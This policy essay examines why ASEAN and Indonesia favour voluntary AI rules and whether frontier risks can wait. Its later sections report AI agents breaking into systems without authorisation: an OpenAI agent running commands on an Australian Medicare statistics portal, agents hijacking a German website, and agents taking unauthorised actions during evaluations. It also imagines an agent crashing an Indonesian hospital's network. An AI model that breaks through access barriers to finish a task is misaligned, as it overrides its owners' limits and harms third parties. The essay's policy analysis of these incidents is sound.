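Indonesia's parliament seems willing to antagonise some of the same companies over copyright. It is considering a bill that would make digital platforms pay publishers for news and would set rules for AI. It could be the first copyright law in Southeast Asia to cover AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia's planned copyright law puts Google, AI platforms on notice* (2026). Organised publishers and journalists want the law, but no comparable group in Indonesia is known to demand tests of dangerous capabilities. Indonesia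 may therefore put investment first mainly where no domestic group is pressing for regulation.

### Compatibility with three larger powers

Wang (2024) asks in the subtitle of *Southeast Asia Artificial Intelligence Governance Guide in Formation* whether ASEAN is "picking no side among global powers". A voluntary guide that borrows from several foreign texts makes it easy to avoid taking sides. An Indonesian company can follow it and still sell to Europe, use American models and train its staff in China.

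Reuters reported that European Union officials toured Asia in 2023 to persuade governments to adopt rules like the EU's, including a duty on technology firms to disclose copyrighted and AI-generated content. ASEAN's draft guide, however, contained no categories of unacceptable risk, which are central to the EU's law. A European Commission spokesperson then said that the EU wanted similar principles but wasn't "seeking full harmonisation".

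But the guide wasn't neutral between the United States and the EU. An IBM executive told Reuters that he was pleased by how closely it matched the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary. ASEAN may have chosen this approach for its own reasons, but it suited American companies and disappointed the EU.

Data protection is the best evidence against this explanation. BowerGroupAsia notes that some ASEAN members modeled their privacy laws on the EU's strict 2018 General Data Protection Regulation. Those members continued to trade with the United States and China. Similarly, Indonesia's AI ethics draft contains an "unacceptable" tier of the kind ASEAN left out in 2023.

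Compatibility matters more for Indonesia now than it did for ASEAN then, because the United States has since made specific demands. The *Indonesia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026), signed in February, bars Indonesia from discriminating against American digital services and requires it to consult the United States before entering a new digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests".

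A frontier-testing law could cause a dispute under the US-Indonesia trade agreement even if it never mentioned nationality. Suppose Indonesia required tests of every model above a high level of hacking ability. Nearly all the models covered would be American or Chinese, so an American company could complain that the law discriminated in practice. Indonesia could answer, with good reason, that the threshold measures danger. But DFDL's *US Indonesia Trade Deal*, a law firm's guide for businesses, points out that the agreement has no binding arbitration and leaves the United States free to impose tariffs on its own. Indonesia might therefore face tariffs even if it had the better legal argument.

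The campaign group Public Citizen goes further, arguing that the agreement would bar many kinds of rules on large technology companies, including rules on AI. It also objects that Indonesian regulators couldn't demand algorithms and source code as a condition of market access. That is correct for a blanket condition, but Article 3.4 lets a regulator obtain source code, and the algorithms expressed in it, for a specific investigation, inspection or examination.

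It is less clear whether this exception covers a model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what it can do, because weights aren't obviously source code. A regulator could test the model without them through the developer's ordinary paid service, so that kind of test is probably safer under the trade agreement.

The agreement doesn't bind Indonesia yet. DFDL reports that it takes effect only after both governments certify that they have completed their domestic procedures. Indonesia hadn't done so when the firm wrote, some time after July 2026. Malaysia and Cambodia have similar agreements with the United States, according to *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026), a comparison by the American technology industry association CCIA. All of these agreements came too late to have shaped the ASEAN guides.

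### Uncertainty about the technology

Senior officials in three ASEAN countries told Reuters that the EU had been too quick to regulate, before anyone fully understood AI's harms and benefits. Their argument is reasonable, since a law that listed dangerous systems in early 2022 would probably have left out chatbots, and amending it might have taken years. Fong adds that officials who write detailed top-down rules often know too little about how firms operate.

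A government waiting for better evidence would presumably fund tests, collect incident reports and set a date to review its rules. ASEAN has set no date for reviewing its 2024 guide, and its closest step to gathering evidence is the testing programme planned with Japan.

The Hugging Face break-in gave ASEAN new evidence in 2026, but the AI declaration its leaders adopted four months later was about small firms. ASEAN spent more than three years on DEFA, so four months is too little time to rule out uncertainty as the reason it prefers flexible rules. But if the next guide leaves escaped models for future consideration, it will be hard to believe that ASEAN was only waiting to learn more.

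Uncertainty also doesn't require voluntary rules, since a statute can let ministers revise the technical details.

### Consultation, influence and authorship

Companies took part in preparing both the ASEAN guide and the Indonesian drafts, and critics can easily claim a larger role for them than the evidence supports. A government consults a company when it asks for comments. The company influences the text if the government changes it in response, and is an author only if it writes some of the text itself.

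The evidence shows that ASEAN consulted technology companies on its 2024 guide. Reuters reported in October 2023 that, according to three sources, the confidential draft was circulating among technology companies for feedback, and Meta, IBM and Google had received it. Fong writes that ASEAN also sought the views of all its members and of its dialogue partners, the outside powers with which it has formal relations. Proving that the companies influenced the guide would require comparing the draft before and after they commented, and ASEAN hasn't published such a comparison. Nothing suggests that companies wrote the guide, which took most of its structure from Singapore's framework.

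Companies can also build influence more slowly, by training officials. In the same 2024 note, BowerGroupAsia advised companies to offer training to the ASEAN Secretariat and member states, which would put the companies in a better position to shape DEFA "so it is attuned to corporate needs". The ASEAN working group's 2025 course with Google doesn't show that Google changed any rule, but lobbyists, who are well placed to judge, expect such courses to be useful.

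The evidence is stronger for Indonesia's roadmap. Wahyudi Djafar, a technology analyst on the government's AI task force who wrote parts of the draft, told Reuters that companies like Meta, IBM and Microsoft had contributed to it, according to The Telegraph India. He is only one source, but he was in a position to know. The companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters. "Contributed" could mean that they sent comments or supplied paragraphs, so it's unclear whether they wrote any of the draft.

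The best evidence of influence is Meutya's account, given in June 2026, that Komdigi consulted American companies and then changed the draft. It isn't conclusive, because officials could have made the changes for other reasons, and the ministry hasn't said what the changes were. Juwita reported in the same month that the government was under pressure from large American technology companies. That could mean anything from a polite letter to a threat to cancel a data centre, which would justify very different conclusions.

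The American government's role is better documented on trade than on AI. Indonesia negotiated the February agreement under the threat of a 32% tariff, according to DFDL. The White House said American companies had sought Indonesia's digital-trade reforms for years, ANTARA News reported. So companies could plausibly influence Indonesian law through Washington's trade demands.

Foreign pressure was most explicit on payments to news publishers. Indonesia promised not to make American digital services support local news organisations through licensing, data-sharing or profit-sharing, according to The Jakarta Post's *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty, media control* (2026). But that pressure had not yet decided the outcome. Lawmakers were still considering such payments in November, when representatives of Google, Meta and TikTok argued against the copyright bill at a parliamentary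 hearing, as The News International's *Tech giants push back against major changes* describes. TikTok's representative also asked for an exemption from transparency duties where AI only assists in making something.

### Do voluntary rules prepare binding ones?

The main objection to voluntary rules is that companies ignore them when compliance is expensive. One reason Fong gives to expect this is that a firm that follows the ASEAN guide properly may need technical, risk and compliance staff, who are scarce. She cites an estimate that the Asia-Pacific region was short of 2.7 million cybersecurity workers in 2023, more than two-thirds of the worldwide gap. In another survey, 41% of privacy vacancies took over three months to fill.

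Fong also sees reasons for companies to comply. Safeguards can protect a firm's reputation and help it compete abroad, and accidents are expensive. In one global survey, 16% of firms put the cost of their worst recent data breach at between $1 million and $9 million.

These incentives work only for losses that the firm itself bears. Suppose good safeguards cost a company $200,000 a year and reduce the annual chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%. The incident would cost the company $1 million and everyone else $9 million. The company's expected saving is

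0.05 × $1 million = $50,000,

so it skips the safeguards. Counting everybody's losses, the expected saving is $500,000, and the safeguards are well worth the money. Frontier risks are an extreme case, because nearly all the harm from a cyberattack on a hospital falls on people who never dealt with the model's developer.

The objection is limited, though, because a binding rule costs a small firm just as much as a voluntary one, and the firm can't opt out. Fong therefore doesn't recommend turning the whole guide into law, but she wants formal legislation quickly for crimes committed with AI. She thinks adding AI provisions to existing laws, such as copyright law, would be faster than drafting new ones.

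Defenders of soft rules reply that such rules prepare for binding ones. Officials and companies get used to common terms and try out procedures, and parliament can later make the useful parts compulsory. Fong makes a similar point when she calls the ASEAN guide a base to build on.

Data protection is the natural precedent, but it only partly supports the claim that non-binding ASEAN frameworks lead to national laws. In 2016 ASEAN's ministers adopted a Framework on Personal Data Protection that expressly created no legal obligations. Thailand passed a data protection law after that, in 2019, and Indonesia did in 2022. But Malaysia, Singapore and the Philippines had passed theirs by 2012, and the EU's regulation is at least as likely as the ASEAN framework to be the source of the later laws.

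Indonesia's experience also shows that a binding law can remain only partly implemented. The country still has no data protection authority, and in June 2026 the Constitutional Court registered a petition to review the 2022 data protection law, according to PPC Land's *Indonesia's data law faces court test*.

ASEAN's binding digital rules have come through trade agreements. The Straits Times reports that DEFA will replace the electronic commerce treaty ASEAN signed in 2019. These agreements now include AI as a subject for cooperation. If ASEAN ever adopts a binding duty on AI, it is more likely to do so in a later amendment to DEFA than in a third edition of the guide.

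Cybersecurity, by contrast, suggests that non-binding cooperation can produce a working institution when one member is willing to pay. In 2018 ASEAN's members agreed in principle to eleven voluntary United Nations norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and eight years later the norms are still voluntary. Cooperation did produce a regional emergency response team, and Singapore promised S$10 million over ten years to fund it, according to BowerGroupAsia. That is only S$1 million a year, but it is more than anyone has publicly committed to the ASEAN AI Safety Network.

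AI policy offers a little evidence against the idea that soft rules normally lead to hard ones. In mid-2024, four ASEAN members had specific AI governance policies, while Fong found only mentions of the subject in Vietnam's broader plans. Vietnam still legislated first, about a year and a half later. Indonesia offers some support for the idea because its 2023 ethics circular led to a draft regulation that would outrank it, but this is weak evidence while the draft remains unsigned.

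The guides also contain very little on frontier risk that a legislature could make binding. Even if Annex A became compulsory, it would still have no question about misuse.

### Ranking the explanations

From best to worst supported, the evidence suggests this order:

1. Investment. Officials said publicly that they wanted innovation, and this reason applies to national rules as well as regional ones. It also explains why the guides are undemanding. Vietnam is the main exception.
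2. Consensus. This probably explains much of the guides' legal form, though only in the weaker version that DEFA leaves standing. It doesn't explain their content.
3. Uncertainty. Officials gave this reason too, and probably meant it, but ASEAN has done little to reduce the uncertainty.
4. Capacity. The inequalities are real and help to explain why members move at different speeds. They don't predict who legislates.
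5. Compatibility. The evidence for the ASEAN guides is mostly outside observers' interpretation. For Indonesia since February 2026, this explanation deserves a higher place, perhaps second.

The explanations at the top of this list are less certain than those at the bottom. Investment and uncertainty are particularly hard to separate, because the officials who told Reuters that the EU had moved too early were also optimistic about what AI could do for their region. A government that wants data centres has an incentive to find the evidence of harm inconclusive. Consensus and capacity also overlap, since a member without inspectors might block a binding text for that reason.

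It is just as hard to tell whether companies influenced ASEAN's officials or the officials already agreed with them. Meta, IBM and Google saw a draft that was already friendly to business, and the officials may have wanted the same guide without them. On copyright, anyone will be able to compare what Google, Meta and TikTok asked for in November with the law that parliament passes. Komdigi could make influence on its AI regulations easier to judge in the same way by publishing the earlier draft, the one it resubmitted in June, and the companies' comments.

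## Whether a region that buys its AI can leave frontier risks for later

Most ASEAN governments have put frontier risks off. Officials and commentators have given several reasons that could justify this, usually one or two at a time. Together they make an argument with five premises:

1. Southeast Asia builds few or no frontier models.
2. Frontier risks lie in the future.
3. Scams, deepfakes and biased systems do harm now.
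4. The region has too few people who can regulate AI.
5. Small states can't change what foreign developers do.

The argument's conclusion is that governments should deal with present harms and leave frontier risks for later, but its five premises can justify postponing only some measures. If developers did ignore small states, it would be pointless for those states to write rules for developers, even if the danger were close. But none of the premises is a reason to leave a hospital's network undefended, because a government can protect hospitals without a developer's consent.

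### Models built elsewhere

As far as is publicly known, the first premise is true. But it supports leaving frontier risks for later only if the harm stays near the developers, and in June 2026 the harm spread further.

OpenAI had told one of its internal agents to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, and adds that the agent lacked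 the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models.

The breach didn't depend on Services Australia using any OpenAI product. The agent went where it expected to find the answer, so a question about dengue fever in East Java could have sent it to an Indonesian server.

Germany was affected as well as Australia. A swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board for other agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

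These cases are weaker evidence of severe danger than the word "hack" suggests. The Medicare portal was an old system that held aggregate statistics, and nobody has shown that the breach caused severe harm. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* and said the agent's visits to three other Australian websites appeared entirely normal. OpenAI told Bloomberg that most of the activity in its wider review so far was routine research, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI’s models accessed public US census, SEC data*.

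An absence of known cases in Southeast Asia supports postponement only if someone would have detected an attack or the developer would have disclosed it. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament on 6 October that government agencies there had received no reports of attacks by unsupervised agents. Australia also had no such report for 83 days after the breach, and its own systems hadn't detected the intruder.

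### How far in the future the risks are

ASEAN's 2025 guide put frontier risks under "future consideration". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report by the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body, partly supports leaving them for later. It divides the risks into five groups and finds that three already cause considerable harm: criminal misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems such as hospitals. It puts catastrophic risks in a separate group because researchers don't yet understand well what would trigger them.

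Cyberattacks, however, are harder to leave for later. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In August 2026, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during security evaluations. The institute's tests predate both models.

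The practice networks used to test models usually have no staff trying to remove an intruder, so a model that succeeds there may fail against a well-run bank. It may do better against a district hospital with one overworked technician.

An Australian government advisory warns that frontier AI is cutting the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in attacks from days to hours, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The starting points are so far apart that the two comparisons probably measure different things. Both end in hours, so a hospital that installs updates once a month would be too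 slow.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shorten the wait further. Britain's institute put them four to eight months behind the best closed models. Even if President Prabowo signed Indonesia's ethics draft at the start of 2027, companies would have until January 2029 to prepare. By then, if the lag held, anyone could download a model about as capable as the best closed models available between May and September 2028. The lag is an average over general tests and may differ for hacking, and companies could stop making their strongest models open-weight. But a government that plans to wait until a dangerous capability appears may have only a few months before criminals can run a model that has it on their own machines.

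The best case for patience is in The Jakarta Post's *Lessons Indonesia can learn from the recent OpenAI agent breaches* (2026), an opinion article that warns against both complacency and alarm. It argues that low-level intrusions like the Medicare one don't change Indonesia's strategic position. It cites research by the evaluation lab Transluce suggesting that the agents were doing ordinary data retrieval and turned to unauthorised access only when something blocked them.

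That is a good reason not to describe the agents as enemies, but it is less reassuring for whoever runs the servers. Hospitals, banks and ministries hold private records and routinely block outsiders, so an agent that breaks in only when it meets a barrier will meet barriers there.

The second premise is reasonable for permanent loss of control, disputed for biological weapons, and out of date for unauthorised intrusions by AI agents, which have already happened, though so far without a disaster.

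### Scams and other present harms

Fraud already does enough harm to justify work on it without a forecast. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that people in East and Southeast Asia lost between $18 billion and $37 billion to scams of all kinds in 2023, though AI's share is unknown. The office also found that mentions of deepfakes in the online markets it monitors for criminal activity rose by more than 600% in 2024. These mentions reflect advertising more than losses, but they do show that criminals want the tools.

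The known damage from runaway agents is tiny compared with these losses. But a government deciding where to assign its next few officials should compare how much they would achieve on each problem, rather than how much total harm each problem causes.

In an invented example, a country loses $1 billion a year to scams and has 500 people working on them. Five more would reduce the losses by 0.1%, or $1 million. The country also faces a 1% annual chance of an AI-assisted attack on its hospitals that would cost $1 billion, an expected loss of $10 million a year. Nobody works on that risk yet, and the first five people could reduce it by a tenth, which would also save an expected $1 million. Five officials would therefore be equally useful in either job, even though the expected harm from scams is 100 times as large. With different numbers, either job could be the better use of their time.

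Some measures against scams also help protect against cyberattacks carried out by AI agents. The World Internet Conference describes criminals who use AI-generated voices to pose as senior American officials and try to access people's accounts. A gang could use the same trick to get a hospital clerk's password in Medan, then have an agent search the network for patient records. Requiring a physical key to log in would prevent the gang from using the password to enter the network. Police units that trace scam payments can also help find attackers who demand a ransom.

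Measures against present harms overlap only a little with those against frontier risks, since labels on deepfakes won't stop an AI agent from entering a database. A government that spends only on present harms will improve its defences against ordinary hackers but learn almost nothing about new models.

### Scarce officials

Lack of capacity is the most understandable reason for delay. Indonesia, for example, has no data protection authority, but richer countries have gaps too. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The assessment relied on public information up to 31 August 2026, so it may have missed confidential channels.

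Australia's experience suggests that even a small task can be demanding. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach in an email to an inbox meant for tips from the public. It arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, and the agency's cybersecurity team found it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. These delays occurred even though Australia has a signals intelligence agency that defends government networks and can call on many specialists.

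Several useful measures don't need AI experts, so a shortage of experts doesn't justify delaying them. The Australian advisory says government bodies don't need the most advanced AI models to stay protected. It recommends installing updates and restricting what software can do first, and adding AI-based defence later. An Indonesian agency could follow the same advice without a frontier laboratory.

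Basic security still takes staff and money. Australia's audit office has repeatedly criticised agencies there for failing to meet these basic requirements. Scarce capacity is therefore a good reason to postpone an Indonesian laboratory for biological tests, but not a staffed inbox. The measures that protect hospitals from AI agents also mostly protect them from ordinary criminals.

### What importers can get from foreign developers

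Australia had more influence over OpenAI than the fifth premise would predict. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for access its models "were not authorised" to have and for how it handled the aftermath. It promised a task force with independent Australian experts and offered help with cyber defence. Australia had called on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to attend a parliamentary inquiry, and OpenAI offered its chief strategy officer instead, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*.

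A company can make these concessions easily. Binding rules would constrain it more, and on 10 November the Australian government announced plans for some. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that developers would have to report immediately when their models misbehave and open the models to evaluation. A dedicated regulator could impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government is also considering making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent such behaviour. But the legislation is not due until 2027, so nobody yet knows whether developers will comply. Australia is also a rich American ally, so a country like Laos may not be able to follow its example.

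Market access is the most direct of three possible sources of influence for Southeast Asian governments. When Indonesia blocked Grok, the foreign company behind it made promises to get the service restored. But a block doesn't affect an agent that a foreign company is testing internally and not selling to anyone.

Data centres might also give a government influence over AI companies. After the Medicare breach, Australia faced new questions about whether to approve these companies' data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Indonesia is in a weaker position because it is asking for data centres. If only Indonesia required incident reports as a condition of a permit, an investor could build across the strait in Malaysia. The condition would be much harder to avoid if both countries imposed it.

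That makes joint bargaining the most promising option. *Generative AI Policy and Governance Considerations for Health Security in Southeast Asia* (Burns, 2024) gives 2025 estimates of about 691 million people and a $4.4 trillion economy for the region. A market of that size could interest any developer, but only if the governments ask for the same thing.

In October, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, met representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Ministers from other countries joined part of the talks, and the governments asked for immediate and full information about AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*, Shanmugam said the companies had been cooperative but called the talks "a work in progress".

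OpenAI replied two days later. It promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore immediately once it was confident that an incident had occurred, which leaves the company to judge when it must send an alert. It set no deadline for reaching that judgement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* quotes its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, who said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set a deadline. His comment suggests that small states can have some influence over OpenAI.

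Access to unreleased models is much harder to get. The United States and Britain have arrangements to evaluate models before release. Anthropic's agreement with Singapore covers testing standards and incident response but doesn't give Singapore priority access to unreleased models. If Singapore can't get that access, Indonesia probably can't either, at least alone. The fifth premise is therefore mostly right about testing before release, though mostly wrong about notice of incidents.

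### Whose priorities the agenda serves

Some critics would object that the discussion so far takes the frontier-risk agenda as given and asks only how much of it poorer countries can manage. Okolo and Raji argue that Western states and companies dominate AI governance and that their frameworks often overlook the priorities of the Global Majority, so countries that had little part in writing the rules have to conform to them. Okolo and Raji also compare dependence on imported systems to colonialism, since the importing countries adapt to technology that others designed for other places.

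The objection concerns AI governance in general, but it applies easily to catastrophic risk. An expert in London may worry most about engineered pathogens, while a mother in Makassar worries about the voice-cloning scam that took her savings. If British and Indonesian officials then spend the year on capability thresholds, the London expert has effectively set Indonesia's agenda.

The agenda could also restrict access to technology. A rule against releasing powerful open-weight models would take away the models that start-ups in poorer countries can most easily afford to adapt. The new American licensing rules for exports of AI chips to Indonesia are a real example of restricted access, though export controls have strategic aims besides safety. Airlangga Hartarto's wish that no single power monopolise AI reflects a similar fear, but he didn't direct it at safety rules.

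One reply is that poorer states may be the least able to cope with the harm. After the Medicare breach, Australia was able to set up a task force, start a forensic investigation and order Services Australia's statistics moved to a better-protected platform. A hospital in a poor district may have one server and no recent backup of its records. Burns notes that health systems in poorer countries have few established local processes for evaluating AI, so they are also less likely to notice that a system is unsafe.

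The critics can accept this and still object, because vulnerability is a reason to provide money, training and a share in decisions. It doesn't by itself mean that Indonesia should copy California's thresholds. Okolo and Raji themselves recommend redistributing resources and giving the Global Majority a meaningful part in governance.

The concern has also spread beyond the West. The World Internet Conference's report, led by a Beijing professor and a Cambridge researcher, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors include Smart Africa and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team, although the report isn't a statement of their positions. China is a leading AI power, so its support doesn't show that countries importing AI share the priority.

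The critique is strongest against limits on open models and thresholds that rich states set alone. It is a weak objection to a duty to tell a hospital that an AI agent has been in its network, because that duty places almost no burden on the importing country and gives it information it lacks.

### An AI agent in a Surabaya hospital

Suppose a company in California is testing a new AI agent, and its staff ask the agent for the number of dengue patients in East Java. A hospital in Surabaya keeps the figures on an old server and refuses access. The agent breaks in and tries to copy the database, which overloads the system that handles admissions, prescriptions and laboratory results. The network is down for three days, and ambulances have to take patients elsewhere.

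The table applies the rules as they stood in early December 2026, along with the pending Indonesian drafts.

| Text | What it would require | Of whom | By when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASEAN's 2024 guide | A risk form, voluntarily | Organisations that develop or deploy AI | No date |
| ASEAN's 2025 guide | Work on common terms for incidents | ASEAN bodies | No date |
| AI Safety Network declaration | Sharing of knowledge, voluntarily | Member states | No date |
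| DEFA | Cooperation on AI and cybersecurity | Member states | No known deadline for incidents |
| ITE Law | No intentional break-ins | Any person | In force, but hard to apply without human intent |
| Personal Data Protection Law | Notice to patients and the authority if it failed to protect their data | The hospital | Three days |
| Ethics draft | Safeguards and monitoring | Developers, providers, operators and ministries | Two years after signature |
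| Komdigi's draft incident rule | Handling of users' complaints | The operator or the ministry | Only if a user complains, and the hospital isn't one |
| Civil-society version of that rule | A report of the serious incident | The company | 72 hours after it learns of the incident |
| Planned rule on attacks by AI agents | Not yet public | Not yet public | Not yet public |

The only firm reporting deadline in force applies to the victim, the hospital, which has three days to tell its patients. The authority that should receive the other notice doesn't exist yet, and the company that ran the agent has no reporting deadline.

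The ethics draft might not apply to the company even after the two years, because the draft exempts lawful, non-commercial testing. Although breaking into a hospital is unlawful, the company could argue that the test itself was lawful and the break-in was an accident. Burns relates the 2024 guide's principle of security and safety to keeping essential health services running during a crisis. But in the guide, that principle applies to the AI a hospital itself uses, and this hospital may use none.

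Suppose the company reacts as fast as OpenAI did in June. It records the incident 54 days after the break-in and emails a public inbox on day 83. If internal delays match Australia's, the president's office hears about the incident on day 92. The hospital knew from the first morning that something was wrong, but for almost three months it has probably blamed an ordinary criminal gang.

Under the civil-society proposal, the company would have to report by day 57, 26 days sooner. That is an improvement, especially if the same agent has been in other hospitals. But the longest delay was the 54 days before the company noticed what its agent had done, and a reporting deadline wouldn't shorten that. Only a duty to monitor agents during tests would, and Indonesia would find it hard to inspect such monitoring in California.

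If a criminal in another country instead downloads an open-weight model and uses it to attack the same hospital, the ITE Law fits much better because a person intended the attack. But no company is monitoring the model, so nobody is likely to report anything, and the hospital's own defences become the main protection.

Indonesia could close some of these gaps cheaply:

- Give foreign developers one emergency contact at BSSN, the cyber agency, and staff it day and night. A week has 168 hours, so one seat needs 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time people, or five or six with holidays and sickness.
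- Start the reporting clock when a company first records an incident, and cover internal tests, near misses and companies abroad. Parliament is already debating a cybersecurity bill that could include this duty. ASEAN could recommend the same deadline to all its members.
- Tell hospitals to keep public statistics on a different server from admissions, store a copy of their records offline, install urgent updates within days and practise working on paper.

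Separating the servers would have helped most in the original case, because the agent could then have taken the dengue figures without affecting admissions. Separating servers requires no knowledge of AI. The 24-hour contact would help other hospitals more than the first victim, because BSSN could warn them while the agent was still active.

These measures wouldn't let Indonesia learn what a new model can do before its release, compensate the patients or reduce the risk from pathogens. Burns mentions proposals to combine AI with cryptography to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. Without any AI developer's cooperation, a government could require laboratories that sell DNA in its territory to do such screening, though buyers could still order from a country with no such rule.
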